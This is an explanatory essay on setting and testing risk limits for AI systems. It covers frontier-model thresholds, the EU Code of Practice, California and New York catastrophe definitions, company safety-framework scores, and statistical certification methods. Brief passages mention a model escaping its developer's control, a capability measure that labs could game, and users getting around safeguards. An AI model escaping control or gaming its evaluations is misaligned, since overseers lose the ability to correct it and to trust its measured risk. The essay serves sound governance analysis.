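It also matters who does the weighing, because a court hears from the person affected, whereas under Article 9 of the AI Act a provider judges the remaining risk before meeting anyone the system will affect. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that the Act offers no review in which an individual right alone could block a system that passes its technical audit. *The European Union's AI Act* warns that the law "may deliver far less than it promises" for fundamental rights. The EU's rights agency, FRA, interviewed developers, sellers and users for *Assessing High-risk Artificial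 Intelligence* (2025), and warns that the Act's broad definitions could create loopholes in its coverage.

Yeung's objection is persuasive against using an error rate to decide whether a practice is lawful, but error rates can still be useful. An agency could first establish that the law allows it to screen claims and that it uses no forbidden grounds, and then set a ceiling on wrong flags for each group. If the ceiling were 1 in 100, the agency would have to fix or withdraw the software when any group's rate exceeded it. Staying under the ceiling would not make a wrongful delay lawful, and a household whose payment the software held back by mistake would still need a way to challenge the decision and get its money.

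## General-purpose models: limits without a fixed use

An agency can cap wrongful flags on benefit claims because it knows what a flag does and whom it affects. The company that trained the language model behind the screening software may know neither. The same model may also draft advertisements, summarise discharge notes and answer questions from anyone with an account. A limit can therefore apply to the model, to each of its uses, or to both.

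### What each kind of limit can catch

| | Limit on the model | Limit on each use |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Must not help an amateur make a nerve agent | No more than 1 discharge summary in 10,000 may omit a drug allergy |
| Can catch | Dangerous abilities that any user might exploit | Errors whose harm depends on the setting |
| Cannot catch | A missed allergy or an unfair flag | Misuse outside every described use; harm that adds up across products |
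| Who has most of the evidence | The company that trained the model | The firm that built the product, and its users |

Harm that adds up across products is easy to miss. Suppose 2,000 firms build products on one model, and each has a limit of one serious injury a year. Together they could injure 2,000 people a year without any firm exceeding its limit. If an update to the model then doubled the error rate in every product, each firm would see about one extra injury, which could be chance. Only somebody who collected reports from all the firms would see that there were about 2,000 extra injuries.

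A limit on the model can also block legitimate uses. Knowledge that helps a terrorist design a toxin may also help a chemist design a drug, and a model that refuses both of them protects the public but hinders the chemist. A company can partly avoid this by giving vetted users more access than the public, which in effect sets different limits for different uses.

#### Passing responsibility along

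A hospital's discharge summariser involves at least three organisations. One company trains the model, a software firm builds the summariser on it, and the hospital uses it. The software firm is the provider and has to show that the summariser rarely omits an allergy, but its evidence holds only for the version of the model it tested. The firm therefore needs advance notice of updates, and it also needs to know the model's weaknesses. The hospital has to keep to the approved conditions. It also has to report omissions, because the other two organisations won't otherwise learn of them.

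In practice these roles overlap. Ziosi and colleagues point out that some companies both train models and sell products built on them, and that customers retrain models for new sectors. They also found no standard way to list what a product depends on or to divide responsibility where one firm's component meets another's. Making the deployer contractually responsible for errors achieves little if the deployer cannot detect them.

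Some people object to any limit on the model, arguing that it is like electricity, whose suppliers are not responsible for everything customers do with it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, accept this as a valid concern but argue that regulators should specify which effects count, considering the scale of potential harm and whether someone downstream could prevent it. They think limits on the model's developer are most justified where a single event could cause large-scale harm and no downstream developer could be held accountable. By that test, the model's developer should be responsible for a chatbot that helps with a nerve agent, while the software firm and the hospital should be mainly responsible for a missed allergy.

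### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of threshold. A risk threshold sets how likely and how severe a harm is allowed to be, so it is a risk limit in the sense used so far. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers extra safeguards, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. A compute threshold is an amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

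The amount of computation used to train a general-purpose model is easy to measure but a poor guide to how dangerous the model is. The model's capabilities are a better guide, though harm also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well society defends itself. Regulators care about risk, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably for these models because there are few past incidents to learn from.

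Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. A risk model links the two types of threshold by tracing the steps from a capability to a harm. The company uses it to work out the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed the risk threshold, and which safeguards would bring the risk back down. Risk estimates should inform decisions about training and release but not determine them, at least until the estimates improve.

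#### An invented case

Suppose criminals make 1,000 serious attempts a year to shut down hospital computer systems. One per cent succeed, and each success does £10 million of damage. A company has a new model that might help the attackers, and the company's risk threshold is £100 million of added damage a year.

Let *A* be the number of attempts, *s*₀ and *s*₁ the success rates without and with the model, and *D* the damage per success. If the number of attempts stays the same, the added damage is

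*A* × (*s*₁ − *s*₀) × *D*.

The company's best estimate is that the model raises the success rate from 1 to 1.5 per cent, but the increase could be ten times smaller or ten times larger.

| | Low estimate | Best estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in success rate (percentage points) | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Extra successful attacks a year | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Added damage a year | £5 million | £50 million | £500 million |
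| Within the £100 million threshold? | Yes | Yes | No |

The release is allowed under the best estimate but not under the high one. Changing other inputs can also reverse the result. If the model makes attacks so easy that criminals try 2,000 times a year instead of 1,000, even a success rate of 1.5 per cent means 30 successful attacks instead of 10, and £200 million in added damage. In the high estimate, safeguards that stop the model from helping with nine in ten attempts would bring the added damage down to £50 million, provided they work as well against real criminals as in testing.

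The company turns the risk threshold into a capability threshold by dividing £100 million by *A* × *D* (£10 billion). The result, one percentage point, is the largest tolerable increase in the attackers' success rate. The company must therefore add extra safeguards once the model can raise that rate from 1 to 2 per cent.

A conventional statistical test would need about 2,300 trial attacks with the model and another 2,300 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference directly. A company will more likely use a sign of ability that is easier to measure, such as whether the model can break into a practice network unaided, and somebody has to judge how the result relates to real attacks.

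The method therefore does not remove the tenfold uncertainty. If the true number of attempts were 10,000, the right capability threshold would be ten times stricter. But the company makes the estimate before it has a finished model and a launch date, when it has less reason to want a low number. It still has some reason, since it knows which models it is planning. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate each step of an attack, so that nobody estimates the total, and letting regulators check the figures. They regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds.

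Estimating likelihood does not necessarily make limits looser or stricter overall. Koessler and colleagues noted that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to a catastrophe, not how likely it was to do so. Ignoring likelihood can make a capability threshold too strict, for example when the people who would misuse the ability cannot access the model.

### What experts think of thresholds

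In the autumn of 2024, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Koessler and colleagues worked, surveyed experts about these ideas. Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). The experts rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement, in brief | Mean score |
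|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay under a threshold | 1.44 |
| Reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions to deploy | 1.22 |
| Panels of different stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Risk thresholds should help set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
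| Risk thresholds should reflect the risks people accept in daily life | −0.02 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts were neutral about whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block deployment, and about Starr's approach of inferring acceptable risk from what people already accept. They gave only mild support to Koessler and colleagues' central recommendation, which is to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. Respondents from private companies gave an average rating of −0.08 to a similar statement, that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds, while everyone else averaged 0.70.

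The survey's clearest result is that almost no respondents think companies should set thresholds alone, which is more or less what happens now. The survey is weaker evidence that thresholds are a good idea at all. Schuett and colleagues did not ask this directly, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. Schuett also co-wrote the recommendation that the survey tested, and only 116 people completed it.

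### Acceptance criteria in the EU Code of Practice

The AI Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. One way to meet them is to sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Code is optional, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, and providers may show compliance by other means. (The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.)

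Its safety chapter applies to models, not the systems built on them, though a provider should consider the software that others can be expected to put its model into. Each signatory writes a framework that describes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, including risk tiers and the safeguards needed at each tier. The signatory also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far.

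Before putting a model on the market, a signatory identifies and analyses the risks and compares them with its criteria. If the risks are not acceptable, it adds safeguards and starts again. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, signatories commit to using this comparison to decide whether to go ahead.

The Code also requires a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues say it should allow for tests that don't show a model's full ability, improvements made after testing, and users who get around the safeguards. In the hospital case, a company that thought its estimate could be off by a factor of ten could act at an increase of 0.1 percentage points instead of one. Ziosi and colleagues report that company frameworks often omit this margin.

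Signatories to the Code may express risk as a word such as "moderate", a position on a grid, or a range of probabilities and euro amounts. Like Article 9 and the draft standard prEN 18228, the Code lets the provider decide how much risk is acceptable. But it makes that choice easier to examine, because the EU's AI Office receives the unredacted framework within five business days of its confirmation, and every update must include a record of what changed and why.

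### What counts as a catastrophe

American states have come closer to setting a numerical limit, but only for severity. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the definition excludes risks from information that is already public.

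The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law's main duties apply to about five to eight companies.

New York's RAISE Act, as first signed in December 2025, set the figure at 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes amendments signed in March 2026 that bring the law closer to California's before it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final version probably uses California's figure of 50, since Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* says both laws now refer to "catastrophic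 risk".

Some companies have their own definitions of severe harm.

| Source | People harmed | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| New York's RAISE Act, before amendment | At least 100 dead | $1 billion |
| xAI's framework, for misuse | More than 100 dead | More than $1 billion |
| OpenAI's framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

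None of the four sets a maximum probability for such an event, so none is a complete risk limit. "Material" rules out trivial chances, but one reader may take it to mean one in a hundred and another one in a million. Britain's nuclear regulator specifies both the harm and its maximum probability in its limit for accidents that kill 100 people or more. The state definitions also depend on how harm is divided into incidents. If a model contributed to ten separate incidents that killed 40 people each, the 400 deaths would not meet California's definition.

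Both states leave the rest to developers, who must publish a framework explaining their approach to catastrophic-risk thresholds. California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. The threat of fines makes companies' commitments more credible, but also gives companies a reason to keep them vague.

### What the companies have written

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. Twelve companies have published safety frameworks. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, scored all twelve in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

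The researchers scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped into four equally weighted areas. Two researchers gave the initial scores and two others reviewed them. A framework got 0 per cent on a criterion it did not mention and 100 per cent for an exemplary commitment, and "we will" scored higher than "we may". The right-hand column covers whether a company defines its risk tolerance and ties measurable thresholds to it, which is the area closest to risk limits.

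| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |

The median score was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best commitment on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from companies not adopting commitments their rivals have already made. In risk analysis, however, even the best commitments combined would score only 39 per cent.

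No company stated its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity, or set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. A few capability thresholds do contain numbers. In OpenAI's framework, for example, a model crosses a threshold for speeding up AI research if it helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, and keeps doing so for several months.

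The scores measure what companies wrote, so their actual practice may be better or worse than the scores suggest. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without publishing the evaluation results it had promised in its framework. A company also gets credit for having a threshold even if the threshold is far too high. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, so Anthropic's score of 34 per cent does not mean that it does a third of what it should. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

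Developers also revise their frameworks. In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind replaced a threshold of roughly doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress with one of "substantially accelerating" progress. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in many of its commitments. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for either company's changes.

Anthropic has since replaced the policy that ranked first. Version 3, released in February 2026 with a long explanation, dropped the company's commitments to pause unilaterally. Outsiders can use the explanation to argue with the decision, but it does not restore the limit. Readers can learn less from the current policy than from the earlier one about when Anthropic would stop by itself.

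### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

A developer's promise to stop unilaterally is hard to keep because a rival may release a similar model anyway. That possibility is also the best argument for judging a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a chosen baseline. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, withholding a second one does little to protect targets such as hospitals.

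Koessler and colleagues favour measuring the increase in risk over a baseline where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, but not where it creates a new one. They want companies to state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks would mean far more deaths than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. But they warn that the baseline is often unclear. It could be a world without AI, the company's previous model, or its competitors' models.

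The choice of baseline can decide whether a model passes. Suppose companies release six models in turn, and each adds £40 million of damage a year compared with the best model already available. All six pass a threshold of £100 million a year, though together they add £240 million. If the baseline had stayed at the world before the first model, the third would have failed, at £120 million. The "boiling frog" problem can therefore arise even if every company estimates its own contribution honestly.

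In several frameworks, a company's limits can depend on what its competitors release. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that SaferAI scored, the company might lower its required safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without equivalent ones. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider risk relative to competitors. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. On a literal reading, two companies that released equally dangerous models in the same week could both fall outside the threshold, because neither model would uniquely enable an attack.

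The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage when others go ahead with weaker safeguards. This is a fair concern for any single company, but it doesn't justify letting total risk grow without limit. A company can sensibly use marginal risk to decide whether holding back a model would help. Someone else, most plausibly a regulator, then needs to compare total risk with a baseline set on a specific date, which stays the same when new models appear.

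### A limit on ability alone

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed that every leading lab agree to a shared limit on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise that limit over time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

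Their suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the *n* words that actually came next, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and raising that probability to one in five lowers the perplexity to 5.

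Perplexity is attractive as a basis for limits because a lab can calculate it during training, long before anyone knows how people will use the model. The calculation doesn't require an estimate of how many criminals there are or how much damage they do. If all labs measured perplexity on the same text, outsiders could compare their models on one scale, and no lab could defend a release by pointing to a rival's.

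On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It can become much better at breaking into computers this way without becoming better at predicting text, which is what perplexity measures. A lab at the perplexity limit could therefore keep adding dangerous abilities through reinforcement learning.

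Even a perfect measure of ability would give a model the same score whatever its use. A model that drafts advertisements for an editor to review would score the same as an identical copy with access to a hospital's network. A small model trained mainly on virology could fall far below a limit on general ability and still help someone make a weapon.

In many everyday uses, risk even falls as ability rises. A more capable model will probably omit fewer allergies from discharge summaries, so a cap on ability could keep the safer summariser off the market. A weak model that wrongly flagged one benefit claim in ten would easily pass under the cap.

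Labs might still use perplexity as they would a compute threshold, as a trigger to stop and examine a model more closely. Under Altman and Brockman's proposal, the lab would then have to show that its safeguards were adequate. To do that, it would need to know how much risk is allowed to remain and in which uses.

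## Testing whether a system meets its limit

A limit is only useful if someone can check whether a system exceeds it. If the limit allows only rare failures, checking takes far more testing than most people expect, even when the system never fails.

### The rule of three

Suppose an AI system that writes discharge summaries may omit a drug allergy from no more than 1 in 1,000 of the summaries that should mention one. The software firm tests it on *n* such cases and finds no omissions. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

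The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening, so

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A limit of 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000 clean trials, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 needs 30,000. A limit of one in a billion, like aviation's, needs three billion. (For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.)

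Even one failure makes the test much longer. Let *m* be *n* × *p*, the expected number of failures. The chance of seeing at most one failure is about e⁻ᵐ × (1 + *m*), which falls to 5 per cent when *m* is 4.74. The same method gives the other rows of the table.

| Failures seen | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Trials needed for a limit of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / *n* | 3,000 |
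| 1 | 4.7 / *n* | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3 / *n* | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5 / *n* | 10,500 |
| 10 | 17.0 / *n* | 17,000 |

One omission in 3,000 summaries gives an upper bound of about 1 in 630, which is above the limit of 1 in 1,000, so the firm has not shown that it meets the limit. The test also doesn't show that the firm exceeds the limit, since the observed rate is a third of it.

The shortest possible test can also fail good systems. A summariser that omits 1 allergy in 10,000 is ten times better than the limit requires, but it still has a 26 per cent chance of failing by making at least one omission in 3,000 summaries. If the firm instead plans 4,700 trials and allows one omission, the summariser has only about an 8 per cent chance of failing, and the standard of proof is the same.

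Drug regulators already use this rule. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect, 3 divided by the number of patients serves as the upper limit on its risk. This can make a side effect look more common than it is, because a trial of 300 people gives an upper limit of 1 in 100 even if the drug never causes the effect.

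*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm. If the people checking summaries notice only 80 per cent of omissions, finding none in 3,000 summaries supports a limit of only about 1 in 800.

### How far a driverless car would have to drive

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more often than the 2013 rate on American roads, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, a company's cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to do so. Waymo's fleet has now driven about that far, but that distance is enough only if there were no deaths.

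Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances for cars that do sometimes crash.

| What the company wants to show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, after a clean run | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20 per cent lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

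The last row assumes that the company wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The mileage in that row depends heavily on how much better the cars are. By the same formula, cars with half the human death rate would need about 1.1 billion miles, while cars only 5 per cent better would need 215 billion.

Even these distances are optimistic, because they are calculated as if the human death rate were known and fixed. That rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so the baseline may change during a test that takes years.

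Lorenzo Strigini notes, in a mailing-list exchange quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that the arithmetic also holds only if the car and the way people use it stay the same. Strictly, every software update restarts the count of miles. Engineers can argue that the old miles should still count because most of the software is unchanged, but then the conclusion depends on that argument as well as on the miles.

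Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving before driverless cars go on sale cannot by itself show whether they are safe. They recommended adding simulations, tests of specific scenarios and pilot schemes, along with rules that regulators revise as evidence arrives.

### Levy and Perl's two-stage certificate

Computers can run millions of trials without putting anyone at risk. Levy and Perl (2026) propose a certification scheme that uses this in *Bounding the Black Box*. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of input variation over which it applies, ε. For a camera, ε might cover a certain amount of glare or scratching. The developer then runs a statistical test that requires only the system's inputs and outputs, not access to its internal workings. The system gets a certificate only if the upper bound on its failure rate is no higher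 than δ.

The first stage is the most valuable part of the proposal because it would stop developers from choosing their own limits, which Article 9 of the AI Act allows, and would let an outsider repeat the test against the same published figures. The second stage has more problems.

#### Sampling around one image

*RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) describes the basic test. The tester starts with an image that the system classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes perhaps 1,000 copies, altering each one at random within ε. For each copy, the tester records the system's highest confidence in any wrong label. A copy counts as a failure if that confidence exceeds a threshold such as 60 per cent.

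Failures are usually too rare to count directly, so the tester fits a normal distribution (a bell curve) to the scores and calculates how much of the curve lies above the threshold. In one of Levy and Katz's examples, the average score is 0.499 and the standard deviation is 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, so about 4 per cent of the curve lies above it.

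The scores followed a normal distribution for fewer than 13 per cent of the 10,000 images that Levy and Katz tried. For the rest, the method rescales the scores and checks them again. With this step, the test gave an answer in 82 per cent of runs in one experiment and 90 per cent in another.

Passing the normality check provides little evidence about very rare failures. Suppose the scores for all but one in a million alterations follow a perfect normal curve, which implies a failure rate of one in a billion. The remaining alteration, a particular pattern of glare, always makes the system miss the pedestrian, so the true failure rate is about one in a million. A sample of 1,000 altered copies has a 99.9 per cent chance of not including that pattern, so the scores would probably pass the check and the estimate would be too low by a factor of 1,000. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the method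 could certify an unsafe system if it misses a narrow weakness of this kind.

Levy, Ashrov and Katz tested the method against exact calculations on small networks and found an error of at most 1 per cent (*Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation*, 2025). But 1 per cent is ten million times as large as a limit of one in a billion.

#### From one image to a whole category

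An extension by Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, repeats the test on a sample of images from one category and averages the results. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality to say how far that average might be from the truth. For *n* independent values between 0 and 1, the chance that the true average failure rate exceeds the measured one by *t* or more is at most

e^(−2*nt*²).

In a trial on a small image classifier, Levy and colleagues used 100 images per category and a margin of five percentage points. Scores ranged from 99.52 per cent for cats and ships to 99.91 per cent for aeroplanes. They calculated the error by assuming that individual scores fall within five standard deviations of the average. If scores can instead fall anywhere from 0 to 1, the formula gives e^(−0.5), so the chance that the true score was more than five points below the measured score could be as high as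 61 per cent.

The test also leaves out ordinary mistakes, because it starts only from images that the system already classifies correctly. This classifier got 6.3 per cent of its test images wrong. A braking system could therefore have an excellent robustness score and still miss some pedestrians in perfect conditions. A regulator would need a separate limit for those errors.

#### Dividing up the risk

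Levy and Perl suggest a risk budget for systems that can fail in several ways. If ωᵢ is how often the system meets condition *i*, and *P*ᵢ is its failure rate in that condition, the budget requires

ω₁*P*₁ + ω₂*P*₂ + … + ωₖ*P*ₖ ≤ δ.

The example is an automatic emergency braking system whose camera must work despite glare, lens scratches and electronic noise. The table shows how a regulator might divide a limit of one failure in a million encounters with pedestrians (all the figures are invented).

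| Condition | Share of encounters | Failures allowed per million encounters in that condition | Contribution to the total, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 5% | 8 | 0.4 |
| Scratched lens | 1% | 20 | 0.2 |
| Electronic noise | 100% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | | | 1.0 |

The budget puts the most testing where it matters most. By the rule of three, testing requires 150,000 trials without a failure for the scratched lens and 7.5 million for the noise that is always present.

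The total is accurate only if the weights are accurate. If a tenth of cars turn out to have scratched lenses, the expected rate rises to 2.8 failures per million, even though every part of the system performs as tested. The total also omits any condition that nobody listed and can miss combinations, such as glare on a scratched lens.

#### Can the braking system pass?

For the braking system, Levy and Perl borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. They point out that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate in advance how many samples such a limit needs at 99 per cent confidence, but they do not give the number. Setting e^(−2*nt*²) to 0.01 and *t* to one in a billion gives

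*n* = ln(100) / (2*t*²) = 4.6 / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸.

A computer that tested a million images a second would take about 73,000 years to finish, and each image would need its own set of altered copies. Even then, the system would pass only if it had no failures in the test.

| Limit | Clean trials needed, counting failures directly | Samples needed with Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 460 | 23,000 |
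| 1 in 1,000 | 4,600 | 2.3 million |
| 1 in a million | 4.6 million | 2.3 trillion |
| 1 in a billion | 4.6 billion | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

Both columns use 99 per cent confidence. Hoeffding's inequality needs more samples because it holds for any values between 0 and 1, however widely they vary, and does not use the fact that failures are rare. Making the limit ten times stricter requires ten times as many trials without a failure, but a hundred times as many samples under Hoeffding. Levy and Perl accept that the inequality is conservative and that a test based on it could reject systems that are safe enough.

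The units do not match either, because aviation's limit is per hour and the test measures failures per image. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour, so if any single misread image could cause a crash, the limit per image would have to be about one in 100 trillion. In practice, one bad image rarely matters because the next arrives a thirtieth of a second later. So a developer would need a model of how image errors lead to crashes before using the hourly figure.

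The scheme as described therefore cannot certify a braking system to a limit of one in a billion. It could work for limits of around 1 in 1,000, where collecting the 2.3 million samples needed is feasible. For much stricter limits, a developer would need a tighter bound or an argument about backup systems like those in aviation. The braking example is a proof of concept, and Levy and Perl report no measured failure rate for it. They say a full validation would require certifying a real system.

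### Choosing a setting that meets the limit

Levy and Perl mention conformal methods as one possible way to avoid the normality assumption. These methods use past cases to adjust a system and work whatever the shape of the data's distribution. In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) developed a version that suits error limits. Their method chooses how cautious a system should be to meet a limit, rather than testing whether a finished system meets it.

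Suppose a program reads hospital notes and alerts the doctor when its score for a possible drug allergy exceeds a threshold. The hospital wants the program to miss no more than 1 per cent of allergies. The hospital tests four thresholds on 999 past notes with known allergies. The results below are invented.

| Threshold | Allergies missed | (Missed + 1) / 1,000 | Notes without an allergy that trigger an alert |
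|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31 | 3.2% | 2% |
| 0.3 | 14 | 1.5% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 9 | 1.0% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.4% | 30% |

The rule is to pick the least cautious threshold for which (missed + 1) / (*n* + 1) is at most the limit, here 0.2. The added 1 counts the next patient's note as a missed allergy. If that note is just like the other 999, it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so the chance that it is one of the misses is at most 10 in 1,000.

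The general formula replaces misses with any measure of loss that has a maximum, *B*. If *R* is the average loss on the past cases, the setting must satisfy

(*n* × *R* + *B*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ limit.

#### What the guarantee covers

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee is an average over both the new case and the past cases that the hospital happened to collect. It therefore does not give a regulator 95 per cent confidence in the particular threshold chosen. If the hospital can adjust the threshold finely, the true miss rate will exceed 1 per cent in about 46 per cent of such calibrations, though it will rarely exceed 1.6 per cent. A regulator that wants 95 per cent confidence should ask for a second test of the chosen threshold on fresh notes. To pass a test on 999 notes, the program could miss no more than four allergies.

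Angelopoulos and colleagues found this variation in an experiment with a program that marks polyps in images of the gut. They used 1,000 images to set the program, with a limit of 10 per cent on the share of polyp it missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it missed 9.87 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many individual splits probably exceeded the limit. The measure of loss also matters, because missing a tenth of every polyp and missing one polyp in ten entirely give the same average, but the second is much worse for patients.

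The method assumes, among other things, that new cases resemble past ones closely enough that their order carries no information. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a worst-case bound for when this assumption fails, but even a small difference between new and past cases can make the bound useless. If the new notes come from a distribution that differs from the old one by only 0.1 per cent, the bound for 999 past notes rises from 1 per cent to over 100 per cent. A hospital that knows exactly how its mix of patients has changed can correct for the change by giving some past notes more weight.

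The limit must also be attainable. *NL2RCtrl* (2026), which applies the method to automatic controllers, explicitly requires that the most cautious setting meet the limit in every case. The allergy program meets this condition because an alert on every note would miss nothing, although doctors would soon ignore the alerts.

Finally, a more cautious setting must never increase the loss. Missed allergies satisfy this condition, but a combined count of missed allergies and false alerts does not, because false alerts rise as the threshold falls. The basic method can then fail badly. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) sets out one repair, which is to judge each setting by the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee but may force the hospital into a very cautious setting. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows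 that the guarantee really depends on stability, meaning that adding or removing one past case should hardly affect the result, so the method could extend to more kinds of error.

### How a good test result can mislead

All these calculations assume that the trials resemble real use. Suppose the discharge summariser passes 3,000 trials on typed notes, but a tenth of the hospital's notes are handwritten, and the summariser omits an allergy from 1 in 50 of those. Its failure rate in the hospital is then at least 1 in 500, twice the limit. Testing more typed notes would not reveal the problem. The firm has to draw its test cases from the hospital's own records and test rare but difficult kinds of note separately.

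Trials also have to be independent. If the firm creates 3,000 notes by rewording 30 originals 100 times each, and the summariser's success depends only on the original, the firm has effectively run 30 trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 10 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

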